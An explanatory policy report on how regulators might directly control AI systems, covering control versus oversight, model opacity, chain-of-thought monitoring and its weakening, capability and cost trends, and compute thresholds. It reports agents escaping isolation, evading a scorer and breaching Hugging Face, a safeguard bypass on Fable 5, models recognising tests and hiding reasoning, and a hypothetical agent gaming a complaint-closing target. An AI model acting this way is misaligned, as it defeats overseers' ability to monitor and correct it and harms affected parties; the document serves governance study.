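# Direct technical control of AI systems as a task for regulators

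## What it means for a regulator to control an AI system directly

Direct technical control of an AI system means setting, checking and, if necessary, changing how the system itself behaves. Much regulation of technology is less direct, punishing companies after harm occurs or limiting what users may do with a product. To control a system directly, a regulator has to determine whether it does what it is meant to do and whether its safeguards against misuse keep people from using it for serious harm. Both are unusually hard to determine for AI, largely because of how companies build it.

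### From model to system

A conventional program follows instructions that programmers wrote. If tax software applies the wrong rate, someone can find the line that holds the rate and correct it. Developers, the companies that train AI models, instead start with a network of simple computing units, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called the model's weights. They feed the network an enormous amount of text, images or sound. When it gets an example wrong, say by predicting the wrong next word, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This first stage, called pre-training, runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

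Pre-training gives the model a broad base of information but does little to shape how it responds to people. In post-training, the developer trains it further on chosen examples, rewards outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check as correct, and penalises bad ones. The model can also learn to refuse dangerous requests at this stage. But a trained refusal is only a tendency spread across the model's weights, so an inspector cannot look up a line of code that reads "do not help with fraud". Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) conclude in *When code isn't law* that nobody can directly audit such systems against regulations as they could with earlier technologies.

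People use AI systems, which combine a model with instructions, tools, filters and user accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. A regulator needs to distinguish the model from the system because a new filter changes only the system, so anyone who obtains the model's weights gets the model without the filter.

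An agent is a system that carries out tasks in many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a browser, a memory or a whole computer. When an agent goes wrong, it may already have sent a payment or deleted files, whereas a chatbot would have produced only bad text.

### Intended operation and misuse

Suppose a retailer sets an agent to reduce the number of open customer complaints, and the agent closes them all without answering. It has met its target in a way the retailer never wanted, even though every user is honest and a filter for dangerous content would have nothing to block. Now suppose a fraudster asks a writing assistant for a warm, reassuring letter from a bank, asking elderly customers to confirm their passwords, and the assistant writes an excellent one. It has done exactly what its user asked, so making it more obedient would only make it more useful to other fraudsters.

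In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) describes a real case that resembles the complaints example on a much larger scale. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. Some 1,200 agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, broke out onto the open internet and tried to evade the automated scorer that graded them. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents, which had acted without instructions from any malicious user.

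Progress on one aim can also set back the other. In June 2026 the developer Anthropic added a filter to its Fable 5 model to block one way of getting hacking help from it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filter also flags harmless coding requests more often. A regulator that looked only at misuse would see the change only as an improvement.

The two aims do not cover everything that worries people about AI. Besides malicious use and malfunctions, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers "systemic" risks, such as the loss of jobs or of people's habit of thinking for themselves. A system can contribute to these risks even when it works as intended and its safeguards hold, so they need other policies.

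### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes "control" from "oversight", which policy documents often use interchangeably, by timing and by level. Control works at the operational level, before or while the system runs, to prevent failure. Examples include a limit in the software, a sealed-off computing environment, a person who must approve each action, and a shutdown procedure. Oversight either belongs to policy and governance or comes after the event. It mostly serves to find failures, repair them, or create incentives to avoid future ones.

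Audits count as oversight rather than control. So does red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail before others exploit its weaknesses. A red team can find a weakness, but fixing it is control. For this reason, Manheim and Homewood hold that oversight prevents nothing without control. Trained refusals and the developer's standing instructions to a model count as control because they act before or during operation. A user who removes the refusals by training the model further has defeated a control, which is different from the model never having had one.

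To control a system, someone must either specify its limits in advance for every situation in which they need to apply, or judge its behavior in real time. Engineers can set the limits in advance for a car's fuel injection, which runs far too fast for a person to supervise, because they understand it thoroughly. Control theory requires a known system and enough feedback from it, and a general-purpose model that strangers use for anything they like meets both requirements poorly. Putting a human in the loop is only a formality unless that person has the time and understanding to refuse.

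Oversight is easier to arrange than control, but it fails if the people doing it cannot tell when something has gone wrong. Someone watching a live system must also be able to step in before the damage happens. Review after the event depends on companies reporting their failures honestly, which they have reasons not to do, and it can correct only reversible harm, such as a fraudulent bank transfer. Because it cannot undo a fatal accident, Manheim and Homewood consider it insufficient against loss of control over AI. They are hopeful about limited, well-understood systems but doubt that either control or oversight will be adequate for many of the autonomous systems that developers propose to build.

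The line between control and oversight depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human inspector who rejects faulty goods. One can describe the inspector as overseeing the machinery, or describe both as a single system with a control inside it. The same seems to hold for regulators. A government test before release is oversight if the developer may ignore the result, but it is part of a control if failing it blocks the release. Manheim and Homewood would probably disagree that such a test is part of a control, because they don't count governance as control. On their strict reading, regulators oversee the people who control AI systems but never control the systems themselves.

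### The developer's levers and the regulator's

The strict reading has some merit, because the developer controls nearly every means of changing a system's behaviour. The developer can retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, restrict who gets access, or shut the system down. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers increasingly layer such measures across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage.

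A regulator has different powers. Where the law allows, it can require, inspect, test, order and forbid. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) includes a simulated regulator whose powers have real counterparts. Its disclosure duty is modelled on the EU's AI Act, its audit on the pre-release testing of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests the most capable models but is not a regulator), and its emergency investigation on the shutdown of the Cruise robotaxis. In the simulation, none of these powers directly changes an AI model. An audit temporarily slows the developer's research, and a sanction also cuts its funding. These effects are modelling assumptions and don't prove anything about real regulators, but they reflect how indirect most of the available pressure is.

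A regulator can bind all AI companies, whereas a single company, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out, can slow its own work but not its competitors'.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5 but has much stronger safeguards. Amazon researchers found prompts that bypassed those safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic cut off all users because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

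Over the next two weeks the company trained the new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI) tested both the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

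Whether the order was justified is still debatable. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile actors could bypass the guardrails, but Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and objected that officials had given the company only verbal evidence, but accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the problem down.

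Who did what is much clearer than whether the order was justified. The government issued the order, ran tests and gave permission, while Anthropic made every change to the system's behaviour. The order also affected far more people than it named, because a regulator's commands can be only as precise as the developer's controls allow, and Anthropic had no means of carrying this one out narrowly.

Stopping an AI system takes both legal authority and technical means, and either can be missing. Perez used two language models to classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. For harms such as deepfakes and fraud, the gap was mostly legal, because somebody could have intervened but nobody had clear authority to. For vehicles and robots, it was mostly a lack of technical means to stop the system. New legal powers would help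 with deepfakes but do little about robots unless the law also required developers to build in a way to stop them.

A regulator controls an AI system directly when it sets a requirement for the system's own behaviour, checks the system itself as well as the developer's paperwork, and can make the developer change or withdraw a system that falls short. "Direct" cannot sensibly mean that an official edits the weights. An order to block a particular technique, followed by a government test of the block, counts as direct control, while a duty to publish a safety policy does not. The EU's AI Act falls somewhere in between on stopping systems. It requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but Perez finds that it leaves open who may order a suspension.

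This kind of control is weakest where the developer no longer controls the system. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored, and the developer cannot recall it. A regulator therefore has to act before release or work through others, such as the companies that supply computing power. Perez proposes an emergency power to order interruptions at the level of computing supply.

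Liability and rules on use are the main alternatives, and neither acts on the system directly. Liability makes a company pay for harm afterwards and lets it decide how to prevent further harm. That is sensible when the company knows its product better than any official does, but it comes too late for harms that no payment can repair. Rules on use bind the doctor, bank or employer who uses the tool. They rest on the assumption that this person controls it, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that AI can undermine this assumption by making decisions and carrying them out without human intervention. The law may then hold someone responsible for an act they did not control. A regulator would probably want to keep both, if only because direct control will sometimes fail.

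For a regulator that does attempt direct control, the work falls into roughly this order:

1. Choose which systems to control, and define what each is meant to do.
2. Get access to the system and to the evidence about it.
3. Test whether the system operates as intended.
4. Judge whether its safeguards hold against people who are trying to get past them.
5. Watch the system in use, and order changes or a stop when something goes wrong.

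## Why opaque and fast-changing systems are hard to inspect

A building inspector checks a beam by reading the plans and measuring whether it is as thick as the rules require. Judge and colleagues argue that this procedure fails for AI systems built with deep learning, which trains large networks on examples. Engineers designed earlier technologies to behave in particular ways, but a learned system's behaviour emerges unpredictably from its training. An inspector therefore can't directly analyse such a system, specify what it will do, or audit it against a rule.

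Judge and colleagues don't conclude that governments should give up on expert agencies, which succeeded in aviation and nuclear power. They expect effective regulation to need consolidated authority, licences, mandatory disclosure of training data and modelling, and the ability to intervene quickly. They also call for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system's behaviour stays within stated limits. In the meantime, they want policymakers to contain the risks of today's opaque models and support research into designs that engineers can prove safe.

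### How much of the argument holds

Every large network is hard to analyse, even when the developer hands over all of its weights. The inspector receives an enormous list of unlabelled numbers, and a single weight usually plays a part in many behaviours.

Researchers can nevertheless get some information from inside the network. They can record a model's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input, and look for patterns that accompany, say, false statements. AISI's May 2026 paper *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on published research and 25 interviews with experts from developers, government, academia and non-profit groups. It lists this kind of probing among the techniques that developers already use, and concludes that such techniques largely work well on today's systems. Jordan Taylor, an AISI researcher writing in a personal capacity, calls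 current oversight decent but not great. Taylor reports that when people deliberately build a model with a hidden goal that it can recognise in itself, auditors can usually find the goal.

Auditing a model for a planted goal is easier than a regulator's job, because whoever planted the goal knows the right answer and can check the auditors' findings. Nobody knows the right answer for a commercial model, so an inspector who finds nothing can't rule out having missed something.

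How hard it is to specify what an AI system should do depends more on the task than on the network. A network that reads postcodes on envelopes is as opaque as a chatbot, but anyone can state what it should do and count its mistakes. For a general-purpose assistant, a rule against helping with fraud would have to cover a fraudster's letter to bank customers, even though the same letter would be harmless if the bank had sent it. This difficulty would remain if the assistant were ordinary software and an inspector could read every line. Judge and colleagues' argument is therefore weaker on this point for narrow systems than for general ones.

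Opaque AI systems are hard to audit if an audit means tracing each rule to the part of the system that carries it out. But regulators also audit by results. For example, they approve some medicines without fully understanding how the medicines work, because trials show what they do. Tests of an AI model give the same kind of statistical evidence, but this evidence has limits. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, so a service that handles a million such requests a day might fail 1,000 times daily.

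Even this bound assumes that the tests resemble real use. Attackers deliberately make unusual requests, and AISI notes that the most capable models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Formal verification would avoid both problems, but it isn't available for large general-purpose models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. A law that demanded such proof today would in effect ban these models.

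### What the law can open up

Writers on algorithms commonly separate three causes of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise, and the nature of the learned network itself. Judge and colleagues focus mainly on the network, but a regulator will face all three, often together, and a legal power has a different effect on each.

Secrecy is the easiest obstacle for the law to remove. The developer knows what data it used, which tests the model failed, and what unreleased models it is running, but it may prefer not to say. A regulator that can demand documents and penalize developers for withholding them can get most of this information.

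In September 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, proposed a narrow disclosure about "opaque serial depth", which is roughly how much step-by-step computation a model's design allows before the model has to write anything a person could read. Companies would work with outside evaluators on verified reports of this quantity for all their most capable models, including purely internal prototypes. The evaluators wouldn't need to see the designs, which are valuable trade secrets. Interviews with employees could be enough, along with a way for employees to tell the evaluators if a report is false. The weak point is probably the reliance on employees, who would need real protection before they contradicted their employer.

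A regulator that lacks expertise may already have the evidence but be unable to use it. A disclosure law can make this worse by delivering thousands of pages of test logs to an agency with two engineers. Legal powers help only indirectly, for example by letting the agency charge fees, pay salaries closer to the industry's, or require the developer's engineers to explain their records.

Ordering a developer to explain a neural network won't make the network less opaque, because the developer doesn't have the answer either. For example, the developer may not know why a model refused a request on Monday but granted it on Tuesday after the user changed one word, and a fine won't produce an explanation. The law can still decide who bears the consequences of not knowing. It can refuse permission for a dangerous use until the developer offers enough evidence from testing, or restrict designs that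 make a model harder to interpret.

Companies can also pass off secrecy as inherent opacity. When a developer says that nobody can know something about its system, sometimes it hasn't run the relevant test, or it has and did not want to share the result. A regulator with some expertise would ask for a list of the tests run before accepting that answer.

### What a monitor can see

An inspector who can't read the network can still watch what the system does. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. A good monitor should catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. The monitor is often another AI model, because people couldn't read the records of thousands of agents in time to stop one.

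The retailer's agent that closed every customer complaint without answering any might output a short message telling the manager that no complaints remain open. The message would be true, so a monitor that read only outputs would find nothing wrong. A log of the agent's actions would show that it closed 400 complaints in a few minutes and sent no emails. That is enough to catch the failure, though probably after some of the damage is done. The log would not show whether the agent had misread its instructions, hit a fault in the email tool, or taken a shortcut to its target.

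The agent's written reasoning might show why it closed the complaints. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. If the agent had written that closing complaints was the quickest way to reduce the number open, a monitor could have stopped it before it closed any. But the text never records all of a model's computation, and a chain of thought that looks sensible is weaker evidence of good behaviour than an alarming one is of bad behaviour.

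AISI's May report also counts internal activations and messages between agents as sources of evidence. The messages matter when many agents work together, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's written reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions, and that the most capable models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. Reading the reasoning also helped weak monitors watch stronger agents, which matters because a government's monitor may well be weaker than the system it watches. According to the paper, a developer can replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller model that reasons for longer, and get similar ability and better monitorability by using more computing power. A regulator could reasonably ask for this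 in a hospital or a power station, where the extra computing is minor compared with the possible harm.

### Why written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) described models' written reasoning as an opportunity for safety that might prove fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could remove this way of inspecting a model's reasoning. The Forum also thought that other safety goals might sometimes outweigh preserving it. For instance, process supervision, which rewards a model for good reasoning steps as well as good answers, may make the model safer while making its written reasoning a less faithful guide to what it does.

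OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. It examines how different stages of development affect a model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning and its ability to control what that reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. Models that predict text better after pre-training also reason better without writing, and some design changes add to the effect. Further training with rewards, and training on text that other models produced, can increase a model's control over its reasoning.

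This is awkward for a regulator because the main causes are ordinary improvements such as better pre-training, and a rule against those would also block better models. It is a problem for OpenAI too, which describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, the written arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own pre-release tests of models. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models can solve much harder mathematical problems than earlier ones could without writing out their working, and are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to. In simulations, a monitor that saw only actions also missed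 more of the unauthorised behaviour of recent models than of earlier ones.

The finding about omissions comes from models that were explicitly told to leave things out, and AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. The simulation that produced the most worrying result had weak defences, and one of the models in it was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions. Monitoring therefore remains useful, but an inspector should give a clean transcript less weight than it deserved a year earlier.

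The decline may not be inevitable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The paper reports that this stage improved monitorability in three test models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors. Nobody yet knows whether the method would work as well on the largest commercial models, or whether developers would pay for it if no rule required them to.

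Experts interviewed by AISI disagree about how much would be lost if written reasoning stopped being useful. Some expect developers to adopt designs in which a model reasons entirely in its internal state, which would remove one of the strongest sources of evidence. Others doubt that such designs will become dominant. A related dispute is whether it would be enough to watch actions and block or reverse suspicious ones. If so, a regulator can concentrate on what systems do and worry less about why. Otherwise, developers will need much stronger evidence about the model itself before release, which Judge and colleagues consider the hardest kind to get.

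### What happens in 18 months

Inspectors could cope better with opaque systems if the systems stayed the same long enough to study. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single capability scale. The best score on this scale has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024.

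Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price of reaching a particular test score has also fallen about 13-fold a year.

Suppose that a government identifies a problem with the best current models and takes 18 months, or 1.5 years, to draft a rule, consult on it and bring it into force. If both trends continue:

- The best score rises by 14 × 1.5 = 21 points, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.
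- The cost of the original level of performance falls by a factor of 13^1.5, or about 47. Work that cost $10,000 when the officials began would cost about $213 when their rule took effect.

The capability figure matches what happened over one such period. Between September 2024 and March 2026, the best score rose 22 points, from 136.6 to 158.6, and ten successive models set new records. Individual scores are uncertain by a few points in either direction, so the order of neighbouring models means little, but a 22-point rise is well outside that uncertainty. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend.

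The 47-fold figure is rougher, because the rate varies with the task and with how new the ability is. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for game-based puzzles, or about 19- to 32-fold over 18 months, and 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics, or about 64- to 83-fold over 18 months. Prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold a year after two years. The abilities that worry regulators are usually new, so the average may understate their problem. In one case, the cost per question of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 725-fold in under 18 months.

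Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. A commenter, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall in price comes from investors' money rather than better technology. This matters less to a regulator concerned with misuse than to economists, because fraudsters get the subsidised price too.

Lower costs also give more people the ability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the most capable models by a year or less. If a rule aimed at a few large companies took 18 months to come into force, the ability could already have reached home computers, where no developer can withdraw it. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which an open-weight model built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for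 about $1,000 each.

### Why an old approval goes stale

Rapid change makes it hard for a regulator to approve a system once and rely on the result, because the product people use may no longer be the one the regulator tested. Epoch AI's records list seven numbered versions of GPT-5, from the original in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Because the same weights serve many purposes, further training can change behaviours that the developer did not intend to change, so a test of GPT-5.1 is only a starting point for judging GPT-5.2.

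A system can also become more capable without any change to its model if it gets better scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools and keeps it working through a long task. techUK's summary of AISI's research, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, notes that better scaffolding consistently improved performance on AISI's tests of hacking ability. If a regulator approves a model as a chat assistant and a customer then connects it to a browser and a company's payment system, the approval covers very little of what the system can do.

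An approval can go out of date because people learn more about a system. Training produces abilities that nobody planned, and users with different aims find things that testers missed. If a regulator had approved Fable 5 on the day of its release, Amazon's bypass would have made the approval out of date within three days, without any change to the product.

Government practice has struggled to keep up, even in bodies that work almost entirely on AI. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that recent progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee the most capable systems. It adds that risks are now emerging earlier, during development, which is before an approval at release would begin.

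### Can flexible rules keep pace?

Making a new rule takes eighteen months, but a regulator need not make one for each new model. A statute can set a lasting duty, such as keeping a system from giving serious help with cyberattacks, and leave the technical details to guidance that officials revise every few months. It can also grant standing powers to demand information, run tests and suspend a system. If a regulator can use such a power within three months, the same trends give a rise of only 3.5 points and a 1.9-fold fall in cost over that period. Judge and colleagues also call for rapid intervention.

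*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes the opposite view, that however fast technology moves, "the law must not chase it". One of its concerns is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The objection is strongest against rules that name a particular technique, because these become outdated quickly and often outlive their purpose. Standing powers stay useful longer, but they leave more to officials' discretion, and a company may find it easier to win over a few officials than a legislature. Flexibility also burdens honest developers, who can't easily plan a two-year project around guidance that changes every quarter.

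For flexible regulation to work, the regulator would have to know when a system had changed. It would need a record of which version and tools each approval covers, and developers would have to give notice before making a significant change to either. The scope of the rules would also have to change as models improve. Redwood's proposal covers any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, so nobody has to rewrite the threshold.

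Someone would also have to measure monitorability regularly. AISI warns that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on, so some loss of monitorability could go unnoticed. The Frontier Model Forum wants standard measures, which would let a regulator compare models and ask for other evidence when a model's reasoning becomes less informative. AISI hopes the best practice it is developing with companies could later inform formal standards, though it isn't seeking to impose requirements itself.

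Quick decisions need safeguards, such as written reasons, a right of appeal and an expiry date. The US government's order against Fable 5 shows that a government can already act much faster than any 18-month rule. But the government published no finding to support the order, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether it had acted well.

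## Choosing which systems to control and defining intended operation

A regulator has to choose whether its rules apply to the model, a particular use of it, or the company that trains it. This choice largely determines which failures the regulator can address. Officials then have to specify in writing what the system is supposed to do, because otherwise they cannot test whether it does it.

### Model, use or company

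Thousands of products can be built on one model. If the model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon, every product without a good filter offers the same help, and only the developer can train the ability away. Acting once on the model takes less work than regulating every business that builds on it, and with an open-weight model it may be the only chance to act. The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that they entered the text only in the later stages of negotiation.

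Rules on models don't cover problems that arise outside the model, for instance when a customer connects it to a payment system. Gardhouse and colleagues call rules built around a discrete model or system "artifact-centric" and expect them to fail against risks that appear only once an agent is operating in the real world.

A regulator can instead set requirements for a system in a particular job. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate when its maker validated it. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. An agency that examined only the model might well have approved it, while a health regulator that required evidence from hospitals would have had a good chance of catching the problem. Rules on use also focus officials' time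 on the areas where failure would do the most harm. The EU's "high-risk" class covers safety components of certain regulated products and eight areas of application, including education and the administration of justice. The same reasoning applies to power and water. In *Load-Bearing* (2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

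This approach works badly for systems with no declared use. Most agents count as AI systems under the EU Act, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that they don't necessarily count as high-risk. Fraudsters don't declare what they use a system for. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so no rule about hospitals or courts would have applied to them.

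That incident is a good argument for entity-based regulation, which places duties on the developer as an organisation. Bank supervisors similarly check a bank's capital and controls without approving each loan. A company outlasts its models, and some of the most important facts are about the company, so testing a finished model would not reveal them. For example, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee and interrupt agents on the company's own systems, and how the company divides its computing power.

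*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, sets out recommendations for the state to write baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent checks during training and development as well as at release. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These proposals are not yet law.

A well-run company can still release a bad model, and a company outside the law's scope can release a dangerous one. Rules for companies also tend to become paperwork, which alone gives a regulator oversight but not direct control.

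A regulator will probably need a mixture of rules. Dangerous abilities belong in rules on models, reliability in a job belongs in rules on uses, and security and experiments inside the laboratory belong in rules on companies. This will create some duplication, and developers will reasonably complain if separate agencies ask them for the same documents.

### The case for resilience

All of these choices assume that the AI system or its maker is the right place to act. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think governments and researchers rely too heavily on that assumption. Because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available, they want defences that still work when a model is badly aligned or misused. They favour a broad portfolio in which alignment is only one part, and they consider resilience, society's ability to withstand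 and recover from harm, the most neglected part.

A bank that telephones customers before it changes their payment details can stop a fraud attempted by letter, whichever model wrote the letter, including open-weight models, foreign models and models that no regulator has heard of. Such checks also make direct control easier, because the controls on the model need not be nearly perfect. If the bank's checks catch nine in ten fraudulent transfers, the model's safeguards could let through ten times as many attempts for the same loss as without the checks, provided that the two defences fail independently.

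Defences outside the AI system can take too long to put in place. Kapoor and colleagues themselves argue that the pace at which AI transforms society depends more on human and organisational change than on AI capability. This slows many harmful applications, but it also slows defenders. A hospital needs a budget and a maintenance window before it can replace vulnerable software, whereas a criminal can start using a new model straight away. Some harms, such as a new pathogen, may also leave little time to recover. Resilience therefore seems a strong reason to spend more on outside defences, but a weak reason to stop regulating the AI system itself.

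### Which models are powerful enough to regulate?

A regulator that targets models or their developers needs a threshold, or it will spend its time on homework projects. Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. For a standard network, engineers estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that the network processes in training. A network with 200 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

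That hypothetical model would be above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, though the developer may argue otherwise. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency and safety at frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as the original run. The European Commission can amend its figure without reopening the whole Act, and California's technology department must recommend any needed updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. The EU's June 2026 amendments delayed the duties for high-risk systems, which are based on how a system is used rather than on compute, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the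 type of system.

Compute has two advantages as a trigger for regulatory duties. The developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so duties can begin before the model exists. Large training runs are also hard to hide. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations occupies about 29,000 chips for 100 days.

But compute measures what goes into a model, and Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* describes how better software lets developers reach the same capability with less of it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, showed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026)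 also reports that most of the models were below 10^26 operations.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so counting later training doesn't bring the total above the threshold. The statement covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov observes in a reply that it is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more. If they did, SB 53 still covers the company, because it has trained at least one model above the threshold. But a Claude model below the threshold would fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model, however well it performed, and Anthropic would not have to publish a report when releasing it.

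The European threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models, but it has the same weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two, and would fall below the European threshold a few weeks later.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many companies, because as chips get cheaper, more of them can afford 10^25 operations, even for models far behind the best. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made this objection to a draft federal bill written by Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In late November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks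 Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks added that the cutoff was about 100 times lower than the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models. He has a point about start-ups, but Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens the case for raising the cutoff, since a threshold near 10^27 would have missed most of the year's Claude models.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, but it doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gap is as large as the rise in the best score between September 2024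 and March 2026. Developers could also game the metric. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) remark that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text poorly, and so look weaker than it was. They still think a limit on loss would do some good alongside other measures.

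Capability is closer to what a regulator cares about. Some developers already name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to create and deploy a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum describes one way to check for such an ability, in which novices simulate the key steps, some with the model and some without, and testers compare the groups' success rates. This is slow and expensive, and it can't start until there is a model to test. Cheaper tests become less informative as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how researchers once cited low scores as evidence that a model lacked a dangerous ability, but models now score near the top of the available tests. A model that gets nearly everything right might be just above the threshold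 or far beyond it.

California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easy to audit and shows which companies can afford compliance, but it does not measure danger. A well-funded laboratory with a powerful model and no sales yet would escape these duties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. That choice will also draw attention elsewhere, because New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

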